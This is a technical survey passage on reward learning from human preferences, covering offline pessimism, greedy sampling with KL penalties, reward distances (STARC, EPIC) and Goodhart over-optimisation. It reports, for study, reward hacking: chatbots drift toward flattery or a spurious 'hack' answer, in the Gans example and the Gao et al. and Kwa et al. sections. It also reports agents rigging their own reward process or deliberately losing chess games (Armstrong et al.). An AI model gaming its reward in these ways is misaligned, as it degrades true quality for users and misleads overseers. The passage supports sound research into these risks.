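For a fixed dataset, no method can improve much on the pessimistic estimator in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, where Λ ≥ 2, d > 6 and n is at least a constant times dΛ². They prove that every method has regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on at least one of these problems. The pessimistic estimator matches this rate up to a constant factor when reward gaps are bounded.

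Methods that skip the reward model still depend on coverage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly from comparisons. It defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on coverage and dimension for every method that relies only on comparisons of answers from a fixed starting policy, including DPO. The bound doesn't apply to methods that gather new comparisons during training, which the next section covers.

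A KL penalty can make explicit pessimism unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that uses the maximum-likelihood reward without adjusting it and computes the best policy under the penalty. They prove that with single-policy coverage, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows only as 1/ε, whereas the unpenalised problem requires 1/ε². Fewer comparisons are enough because the penalty limits how much training can raise the probability of an overrated answer, such as the chatbot's rare bad answer in the first section. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight λ, no answer's probability can exceed e^(1/λ) times its reference probability, so the protection is weak when λ is small.

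This result is consistent with the failure of the greedy policy, because that policy has no penalty and may put all its probability on one answer. Wu and colleagues also measure error by the reward minus the penalty, so a chatbot can do well by their measure while getting much less reward than the best unpenalised policy.

### Rankings of several answers

Developers often ask people to rank K answers to a prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on:

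P(y₁ first, …, y_K last) = Π_k exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(r(x, y_j)).

For three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best one with probability 0.67 and then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct with probability 0.49.

A learner can maximise this likelihood directly. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge at the rate √(d/n), where n now counts rankings, and that both give good policies when combined with pessimism. Their bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K², but they think this comes from a loose proof. With large datasets the full likelihood is at least as accurate as the pairwise method, and in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9 its error was smaller, by a wider margin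 at K = 9.

Pairs from one ranking contain overlapping information. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds nothing. For answers of equal quality, one can calculate that a ranking of four, which contains six pairs, is worth about 3.8 separate comparisons, and a ranking of nine, which contains 36 pairs, is worth about 12. Counting the pairs as independent data therefore overstates the precision of the reward model. Longer rankings are also harder for the person doing the ranking, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at a time.

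### Whole trajectories and nonlinear rewards

The same analysis applies when a robot's owner compares trajectories, with each trajectory's features summed over its steps. Longer tasks allow larger gaps between two returns, so κ shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The owner might instead compare single actions by their optimal Q-values, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues when both actions start from the same state. In that case the estimate still converges, but pessimism is harder to apply because the data give a confidence set for the value of acting optimally after each action, while scoring a policy requires bounds on the value of following that policy.

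Assuming linear rewards is a more serious restriction, since developers usually train the whole network, not only its last layer. For smooth nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound, but one of its terms depends on the curvature of the reward in its parameters and does not shrink as n grows. The true parameters minimise the expected loss, so the term may reflect a limit of the proof technique rather than of the method.

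Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by never measuring error in the parameters. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any class of reward functions that contains the true one, including rewards that depend on a whole trajectory. Its confidence set contains every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin of the maximum. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set, measured relative to the average return of a reference distribution of trajectories. They prove that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover. Their analysis replaces d with the logarithm of the number of small brackets needed to contain all the choice probabilities the class allows. For linear rewards this logarithm is roughly proportional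 to d, and their guarantee recovers that of Zhu and colleagues.

More generally, their coverage coefficient is the worst ratio, over the class, of the error in the target policy's advantage over the reference to the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. Covering every individual step isn't enough. Suppose every comparison is between a clip in which the robot wipes the table but leaves the floor dirty and one in which it sweeps the floor but leaves the table dirty. Each chore appears in half of the clips, but the owner's choices show only which chore matters more to her, not whether doing both is better than doing neither. A learner that observed a separate reward for each chore could determine that too. Zhan and colleagues prove a general separation of this kind between learning from comparisons and learning from observed rewards.

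This generality makes the method hard to compute. Finding the policy with the best worst case is intractable in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty term in practice. They extend the guarantee to unknown dynamics by adding a confidence set for the transitions, and to comparisons of single actions under an extra assumption about how clearly the best action beats the rest.

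### Fitting scores or fitting differences

When the data include a numerical score for each answer, such as a rating, the developer can fit either the scores or the differences between them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) work out when each is better. They assume that a score is the sum of a part the model can represent, an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, and noise.

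The prompt's contribution to the ratings can give a pointwise fit the wrong sign. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of length 1 and 2 with ratings of 4 and 5, and a hard prompt has answers of length 3 and 4 with ratings of 1 and 2. On each prompt, an extra unit of length adds a point. But the best straight line through all four ratings has a slope of -1, so a model that scores answers only by length will score the shorter answer higher on every prompt. Fitting the differences within each prompt gives the correct slope of +1.

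Lee and colleagues prove this advantage for any finite class of candidate rewards. Their error bound for the pointwise fit includes a term for how badly the best candidate matches the scores, which remains no matter how much data there is, but their bound for differences has no such term. For linear rewards, neither method is always more accurate. If prompts have no effect of their own and the answers to each prompt are nearly the same length, differencing removes most of the useful variation. For example, with lengths of 1 and 1.1 on one prompt and 4 and 4.1 on another, the slope estimated from differences has about 900 times the variance of the pointwise slope.

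These results concern differences between observed scores, so they don't show that asking people to choose is better than asking them to rate. They do identify one benefit of score differences that choices share, which is that any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

### A low loss with the wrong ranking

Training reduces the logistic loss, but the developer usually cares whether the reward model ranks answers correctly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether a loss close to the best achievable implies a ranking error close to the best achievable. They consider model classes that can rank any single pair correctly but, for some pairs, give both answers almost the same score whatever the parameters. They argue that neural networks have this property because they are continuous and some answers differ very little. For such classes, they prove that no useful bound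 relating the two gaps, in loss and in ranking error, holds for all data distributions.

The proof uses a single pair of answers. Suppose people always prefer the second answer, but no model in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.001. The best model has a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.001)) = 0.6926. A model that scores every answer 0 has a loss of 0.6931, only 0.0005 higher. If ties go to the first answer, that model ranks the pair wrongly every time. As the achievable separation shrinks, the difference in loss approaches zero, but the ranking error stays at 100%.

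The best model in this example ranks the pair correctly, so the error occurs when training stops slightly short of the minimum. The example also falls outside the assumptions of Zhu and colleagues. If the Bradley–Terry model held and the true reward belonged to the class, people would be almost evenly split on such a pair, and choosing the wrong answer would lower the true reward by at most 0.001. The theorem matters when people firmly prefer one of two answers that the network represents almost identically, such as two medical instructions that differ by one digit in the dose. Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring a minimum gap between the scores. They recommend a larger gap for answers that differ more in meaning, because a large fixed gap would force the model to give synonyms very different scores.

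### Distance from practice

Liu, Shi and Sun describe several ways language-model training departs from these theorems. The standard model assumes that all annotators share one reward function, but PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and it is unclear whether the target should be their average preference or something else. A later section covers the separate problem of a wrong model of the annotators. The classical theory of confidence intervals for Bradley–Terry scores also assumes a fixed list of items, but a chatbot keeps producing answers that nobody has compared. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, because training shifts the chatbot's answers away from those in the dataset.

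Developers mostly use approximate forms of pessimism. Some average the scores of several reward models. Others subtract a multiple of an uncertainty score from the reward, and that score can be the disagreement among such models. Liu, Shi and Sun present these as ways to make training less sensitive to reward errors. Neither method provides a confidence set known to contain the true reward, and disagreement is informative only if the models differ where the reward estimate is unreliable. If every model trains on the same dataset, they will all learn from the same lucky win for flattery and may agree closely. If each trains on a random resample of the comparisons, about 37% of the models will miss that comparison, and the models' estimates for flattery are much more likely to diverge.

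## What changes when the learner chooses its own data?

A learner with a fixed dataset depends on whoever chose the comparisons. If it can ask for new ones, the new comparisons correct some of its mistakes. After the lucky win for flattery, for example, the chatbot would start to flatter, so people would compare more of its flattery with plain answers. The flattery would usually lose, and the learned reward for it would soon fall.

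The opposite mistake, underrating a good answer, can last forever. Suppose a concise answer has a true reward 1 higher than the standard answer's but loses its only comparison. A chatbot that always gives the answer with the highest learned reward won't give the concise one again, so nobody compares it again.

### Trying what might be good

The classical remedy is optimism, which reverses pessimism by scoring each option at the highest value consistent with the data. After a single comparison, the concise answer could still be excellent, so the learner tries it. If the answer is good, the learner loses nothing by trying it. If it is bad, new comparisons lower its highest possible value and the learner moves on. Optimism only makes sense when new data will follow, because with a fixed dataset it would favour the options that nobody had checked.

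Xu and colleagues published finite-time guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning in 2020. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee followed in 2021 with dueling reinforcement learning, in which a person compares whole trajectories. Guarantees for learners that gather data as they go usually bound the regret summed over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ J(π*) − J(πₜ) ],

where π* is the best policy and πₜ the learner's policy in round t. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero. Wu and colleagues cite √T as the classical lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, so in the worst case the average falls no faster than 1/√T.

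These bounds need no coverage assumption, because the learner can collect whatever data it lacks. They depend on how long that can take, which theorists often measure by the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the number of times the learner can meet a question on which the reward functions that fit all the earlier feedback still disagree. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. But if the learner knows only that one of a million answers is good and the rest are worthless, each failed answer rules out only one candidate, so the eluder dimension is about a million.

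Optimism is also hard to implement. The learner must find, for every answer, the highest value consistent with the data, and Wu and colleagues note that this often takes a great deal of computation outside simple settings.

### Sampling from the current best estimate

With a KL penalty, the learner can do without optimism. Wu and colleagues prove this for the following algorithm:

1. Start with the reference policy π_ref as the current policy.
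2. Draw a prompt, then one answer from the current policy and one from π_ref.
3. Ask a person which answer is better.
4. Fit the reward r̂ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
5. Make the new policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/λ), and return to step 2.

This is called greedy sampling because it uses the current estimate without adding a bonus for uncertainty. The policy is still random. The penalty is always measured against the original reference policy, not the previous round's policy.

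The theorem requires the true reward to be one of N candidates, all with values between 0 and 1, though the argument extends to infinite classes that a finite number of candidates can approximate. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem also assumes that the penalty weight λ and the reference policy stay fixed, that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood reward. Each task consists of giving a single answer, so the result does not cover a robot whose actions affect its next state.

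As with fixed datasets, Wu and colleagues measure regret on the penalised objective,

J_λ(π) = E[ R*(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and π* is the policy that maximises J_λ, not the one with the highest reward. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that this regret grows only logarithmically in T, with a factor for the eluder dimension. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed that factor for the same algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is of order

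(1/λ) · e^(2/λ) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof is easiest to follow when the learner gives one answer per round and sees a noisy score for it. The first step is to show that the penalised regret in a round is at most 1/λ times the expected squared error of the learned reward. The error is squared because the penalised optimum changes smoothly with the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, one is worth 1 and the other 0, and λ = 1. A learner that estimates the gap at 0.9 instead of 1 has a regret of 0.0010 per round. One that estimates it at 0.8 has twice the error and about four times the regret, 0.0042.

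Next, fitting the reward to the past data keeps the total squared error over earlier rounds below a constant times log(NT/δ), but the error that matters is on answers the learner may give now. The penalty keeps every policy within a factor of e^(1/λ) of the reference, so any two policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2/λ), and the new answers resemble the earlier ones. This makes the squared error in round t at most of order e^(2/λ) · log(NT/δ)/t, and summing 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

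Exploration thus comes from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the concise answer half the time, and the learner underrates that answer as much as the range from 0 to 1 allows. With λ = 1, the trained policy still gives it 27% of the time. The second answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, so half of all comparisons are between the concise answer and the standard one, and the error cannot last. But the regret counts only the first answer. If a user sees both, the regret leaves out half of what they see, and that half comes from the reference policy, which never improves.

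Both papers also cover the case where people's choices fit no reward, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The learner then estimates the choice probabilities directly and looks for a policy that no other policy beats, with both policies penalised for diverging from the reference. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case, with e^(3/λ) instead of e^(2/λ).

### When the penalty shrinks

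Suppose again that one of a million answers is worth 1 and the others 0, and that the reference policy gives all of them equally often. With λ = 1, the optimal penalised policy gives the good answer less than three times in a million. A learner that never finds the good answer and keeps to the reference policy accumulates a penalised regret of only 0.7 over a million rounds, even though it loses nearly 1 in true reward every round.

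A designer who wants the good answer has to weaken the penalty. For the penalised optimum to give that answer half the time, e^(1/λ) must be about a million, so λ must be about 0.07. The factor e^(2/λ) in the bound is then about a trillion.

Optimistic algorithms have a different weakness. Wang and colleagues construct one for comparisons whose regret is of order

min{ D/λ, √(DT) },

up to logarithms, where D is the eluder dimension. The table shows how the factors that depend on λ grow.

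| Penalty weight λ | Factor in the greedy bound, (1/λ)e^(2/λ) | Factor in the optimistic bound, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |

The greedy bound is better when e^(2/λ) log T is smaller than the eluder dimension D. With λ = 1 and a million rounds, D must be above about 100, which is plausible for a large model. With λ = 0.1, the greedy bound is useless in practice. Even if its unknown constant is 1 and there are only 1,000 candidate rewards, it exceeds the largest possible regret for nearly 3 trillion rounds. As λ goes to zero, the optimistic bound levels off at √(DT), the usual rate without a penalty, while the greedy bound grows without limit.

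Simulations show the same change, though only on toy problems. Wang and colleagues used three prompts, three answers and five candidate rewards, and varied λ from 2 down to 0.0005 over 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but the optimistic algorithm overtook it as the penalty weakened. Their learner saw scores and gave one answer per round, so it had no separate draws from the reference. Greedy sampling with comparisons has them, so it may cope better with a weak penalty than this experiment suggests. Wu and colleagues simulated learning from comparisons with six possible answers and λ = 1, and found that optimism did slightly better than greedy sampling.

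### Finding only the best answer

A learner can incur penalised regret even when it ranks the answers correctly, because its probabilities are slightly wrong. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, April 2026) excludes this part by using temperature-zero regret, the true reward lost by giving the answer that the learned reward ranks first. With two answers worth 1 and 0 and λ = 1, a learner that estimates the gap at 0.5 has a penalised regret of 0.028 per round but a temperature-zero regret of 0, because it ranks the better answer first.

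Kang proves that the expected total of this regret stays below a fixed number, however long greedy training continues. The true reward must belong to the model class, and the class must be compact, so that finitely many candidates can approximate all of it. The key condition is that, under every reward in the class, the best answer to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. This margin ensures that once the estimate is close enough to the true reward, its top answer is right. The chance that it isn't close enough falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total expected loss is finite. For a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, the expected loss itself falls exponentially.

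A language model would have difficulty meeting the margin condition, because a chatbot can usually add a comma to its best answer and get another that is almost as good. Even in Kang's simulation, with six possible answers, the program rejected 46 random problems before it found one with a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The fitted class still violated the condition, as Kang acknowledges, because it included a reward of zero everywhere. On the selected problem, regret fell to almost zero within 100 rounds for λ equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

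Kang's fixed number also grows quickly as the penalty weakens. For pairwise comparisons and rewards between −B and B, it grows at least in proportion to e^(8B/λ). One reason is that this version of the algorithm draws both answers from the current policy, and the learner gets no information from a pair when the two answers are the same. If the learner underrates the concise answer as before, the answers differ in 39% of pairs when λ = 1, but in only about one pair in 11,000 when λ = 0.1.

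### When no candidate reward is right

All these results assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and answers, of the candidate that keeps this largest error smallest. For an optimistic algorithm, they prove a penalised regret of order

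(1/λ) · [ D log(NT/δ) + T ζ² ].

The new term grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee no longer implies that average regret goes to zero. With ζ = 0.1 and λ = 1, it allows a loss of about 0.01 per round indefinitely, up to a constant. The loss in the example with two answers has the same order of magnitude. A learner that rates the better answer 0.1 too low and the other 0.1 too high estimates the gap as 0.8 and loses 0.0042 per round. More data won't help if the class contains nothing closer.

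The error matters more in longer tasks. For tasks of H steps, Hong and colleagues define ζ by how well the candidates can represent the value of each step, and the new term becomes H³Tζ²/λ, up to logarithms. With 20 steps, H³ is 8,000. ζ is also a worst-case error, so one badly misjudged answer makes it large even if the chatbot never gives that answer.

Two further conditions limit how well this result applies to RLHF. The learner observes noisy rewards rather than comparisons, and Hong and colleagues leave preferences to future work. The learner also needs to know ζ in advance, because the exploration bonus depends on it. If ζ is unknown, they suggest running the algorithm with a range of guesses and selecting among them, which adds some overhead.

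An upper bound doesn't prove that the loss must persist, but *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a case where it does. A robot takes orders from a person and can outperform her only by sometimes disobeying. If its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about, it keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability, however long the two interact.

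### An agent that steers what it learns

The algorithms above choose data in a limited sense. Each round, they maximise the current estimate without planning how their answers will change later estimates. An agent that learns its reward and maximises it within one lifetime can make such plans. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong.

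They describe a learning process as a rule P(R | h), which turns a complete history h of actions and observations into probabilities for reward functions. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward is a fact about the environment μ that the agent can only discover:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ q(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where q does not depend on anything the agent does. It is riggable if the agent can change the reward function that it expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen, by changing its policy. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but a process can escape being riggable and still be open to influence.

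The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. A child who adopts banking will get a reward of 10, and one who adopts medicine will get 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Kind of process |
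|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, banker or doctor with equal chance | Either career, 50% each | Either career, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal chance, independently | Either career, 50% each | Either career, 50% each | Influenceable but not riggable |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last row, the child picks its own reward by asking the mother. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by 1, whichever career followed, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it gets by asking the father. Yet by the standards of either career, asking the father would be better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a riggable process can lead an agent to make such choices, which are certain to lower its reward under every reward function it might learn.

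A process that isn't riggable can also fail. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whichever it chooses, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be for a black win, so the process is not riggable. But against an equal opponent the agent wins only about half its games, and it can lose nearly all of them on purpose. It therefore chooses to be rewarded for its opponent's wins and plays to lose.

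Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. That uninfluenceable process can assign odd rewards. In one version for the middle row of the table, a child whose parents both favour banking gets 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The designer therefore has to check both that the equation has the right form and that q links each environment to a reward that people would endorse.

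The regret theorems for greedy sampling assume that the person's reward is fixed before the first round and that no answer can change it. A chatbot that alters its users' tastes would violate that assumption, even if the change was unplanned, so the theorems would not cover it.

### A person who teaches on purpose

The person can also adapt to the learner. Hadfield-Menell's thesis presents cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models reward learning as a game between a person who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both are scored on the same reward, so the person has a reason to consider what an action teaches the robot as well as what it achieves. Hadfield-Menell reports that solutions in which the person teaches can be substantially more efficient than methods based on imitation.

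The glasses example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose success is worth 10 and the penalty for an accident is 5, 20 or 1,000, each equally likely. The owner can give one demonstration, either on the ordinary floor or on the non-slip mat, where accidents are ten times rarer. An owner with a penalty of 5 rushes in both places, one with a penalty of 20 takes care only on the floor, and one with a penalty of 1,000 takes care in both.

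If the robot sees the owner take care on the floor and assumes she was just doing her job, the penalty could be 20 or 1,000. To be safe, it will take care on the mat too, which loses 1.7 if the penalty is 20. Suppose instead that the robot knows she is teaching. An owner with a penalty of 1,000 would have demonstrated care on the mat, which no other owner would do, and an owner with a penalty of 5 would have rushed on the floor, so care on the floor means the penalty is 20. One demonstration is therefore enough to identify any of the three penalties.

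The robot's inference fails if the owner wasn't teaching. If her true penalty is 1,000 and she was just working on the ordinary floor, the robot infers a penalty of 20 and rushes on the mat, where rushing is truly worth −0.1 and care is worth 8. The loss grows without limit as the true penalty grows. Hadfield-Menell finds the same danger when a robot repeatedly chooses among several options, guided by the choices of a person who doesn't know at first which is best. If the two share a code, her choices can serve purely as messages and the pair can learn as fast as possible. But if the robot decodes her choices differently from the way she encodes them, it can do arbitrarily badly.

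## How wrong can a learned reward be and still be safe to optimise?

A learned reward will contain some error however carefully the learner chooses its data. The numerical difference between the learned and true rewards is a poor measure of that error. In the glasses example, a learned accident penalty of 5 is off by 15 and makes the robot rush, while one of 100 is off by 80 and does no harm. Doubling every reward can also change the numbers a lot without changing any decision, but rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for success are almost the same numerically and make the robot do opposite things.

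### When two rewards agree about every policy

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem of Skalse and Abate, which states that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The "if" direction is easy to check, since none of these changes alters the order of the policies' returns.

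The other direction is easier to see geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is then a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for the action. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in one direction across it. Two rewards rank every point of the solid alike only if they increase in the same direction. They can then differ only in scale and by terms that add the same amount to every policy's return, and shaping and S'-redistribution are the only changes that do this.

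If the learned and true rewards differ in direction at all, some change of policy raises the learned return and lowers the true one, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The useful question is therefore how much such a change can lower the true return.

### Building a STARC distance

A STARC distance ("standardised reward comparison") measures how far apart the two directions are. One version works as follows:

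1. **Standardise.** Fix any policy π and replace each reward R by c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ V^π(S') ] − V^π(s), where V^π(s) is the expected return from s under π. This is the gain from taking action a once instead of following π. Rewards that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution give the same result.
2. **Normalise.** Divide c(R) by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to remove the scale. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
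3. **Compare.** Take half the straight-line distance between the two results. For rewards that aren't zero after the first step, this gives 0 if they rank policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

In the two-state world, demonstrations could not distinguish the true reward from another reward that failed once the two actions swapped effects. The table shows both rewards after the first step, with π as the policy that chooses between the two actions by coin flip.

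| State and action | True reward, in training | Rival, in training | True reward, after the swap | Rival, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| A, stay | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| B, stay | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| B, move | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The columns match in training, so the distance is 0. After the swap, the rival is equivalent to the negative of the true reward, so the distance is 1. The distance therefore has to be computed with the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work, as Skalse and colleagues recommend.

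### What the distance implies about regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage. Let R* be the true reward, R̂ the learned one and J the true return. For each environment there is a constant U such that, whenever R̂ ranks a policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R*, R̂).

If π₁ is optimal and π₂ is the policy that training produces, the left side is the regret. When the distance is small, the two rewards, once rescaled, give every policy nearly the same return, apart from a constant. If these rescaled returns differ by at most e, ignoring the constant, and π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the learned reward, then π₂'s return under the true reward is at most 2e below π₁'s.

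They also prove a lower bound on the worst-case loss. There is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards R* and R̂, some policies π₁ and π₂ exist where R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, but switching from π₁ to π₂ causes a true loss of at least L · (max J − min J) · d(R*, R̂). Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

These bounds cover every pair of policies, which is more than a perfect optimiser needs. The learned penalty of 100 leaves the robot's best policy unchanged, but the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards isn't small. The learned reward gives a slightly higher return for moving half the glasses carefully and then rushing (−0.8) than for rushing at once (−1), although the true returns are 5.6 and 7. A robot limited to those two policies would lose 1.4 in true return, more than half the gap of 2.4 between the best and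 worst policies. Covering every pair is still useful because training often stops short of the optimum.

### The earlier EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier measure in 2020, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC also removes shaping, but it averages over states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution and doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it can't remove S'-redistribution, which depends on them. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards.

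In the two-state world, the EPIC distance with uniform draws between the rival and the true reward is 0.71 both before and after the swap, although the two rewards are equivalent before it and opposite after it. But if the learner records the rival as −0.9 for every step that ends in A, the EPIC distance is 0, and this version is safe in both environments. EPIC is therefore informative when nobody knows where the robot will work. Its regret bound holds under any dynamics, but is proportional to the size of the true reward's values. Large shaping terms can make those values huge even when all policies have nearly the same return, and the bound is then too loose to be of much use.

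Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding STARC distance.

### What optimisation does to a small error

Computing either distance requires the true reward. A developer can usually measure only the learned reward's error on data like the training data, and optimisation moves the policy away from those data. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt, and the learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that earned approval in the training data.

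| Answer | Frequency before training | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability on answers drawn from the untrained chatbot, but it gives the worst answer the highest score. Training with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each answer's frequency by exp(r/λ), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's learned reward, with the following results.

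| Penalty weight λ | Frequency of the hack | Average learned reward | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.4 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while true acceptance rises and then falls. At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers remain, training can increase the learned reward further only by replacing good answers with the hack. Below a λ of about 0.008, the chatbot is worse than before training.

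The correlation of 0.88 makes the error look small only because it weights each answer by its frequency in the data, and the hack is rare. A STARC distance computed with a coin-flipping policy gives the three answers equal weight. The correlation is then exactly zero, and the distance is 0.71.

The best-known early measurements of this pattern come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2022. They used a "gold standard" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its judgments, and optimised a language model against the second. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the language model's performance on the gold standard rose and then fell, and that the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes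 a target.

Karwowski and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside language. They drew random true and learned rewards in grids, trees and random environments, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. So over-optimisation is common but far from inevitable, at least when the errors are random. Human feedback may produce other kinds of error, such as approval of flattery, so this percentage is not an estimate for chatbots.

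### What a KL penalty can and cannot limit

The penalty helps in Gans's example if λ is well chosen, but nothing in the learned reward shows that 0.035 is a good value and 0.005 a bad one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a more serious failure, which can occur at any λ. In it, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error X and ask how often X is extremely large under the reference policy. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

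e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the error X in the learned reward satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers from the reference policy. A policy that makes such errors once in 100 answers gains at least about 10 in average learned reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. A policy that makes errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains about as much, at a divergence of 0.00015. By making larger errors more rarely, a policy can reach any average learned reward, however high, while the KL penalty goes to zero. Its answers are almost the same as the reference policy's, so its true quality is about the same, provided that true quality isn't itself heavy-tailed. If instead P(X > x) = e^(−x), gaining 10 in this way requires a divergence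 of about 10, however large and rare the errors are.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for language models whenever the learned reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. The usual formula for the best penalised policy also fails, because exp(r/λ) has an infinite average. Other policies also score well, so whether training would find these ones depends on the algorithm. Capping the reward prevents this problem, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But a small λ can still be unsafe with a capped reward, as in Gans's example, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.

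Their positive result requires light tails and an error that is independent of true quality. If quality has no upper limit and the learned reward has a continuous distribution, the average quality of the best penalised policy grows without limit as λ goes to zero. For example, if quality and error are independent standard normal variables, training raises the average of each by 1/λ, so half of the gain in learned reward comes from higher quality. Independence is a strong condition. It fails in Gans's example, where the answer with the largest positive error is also the worst, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice too.

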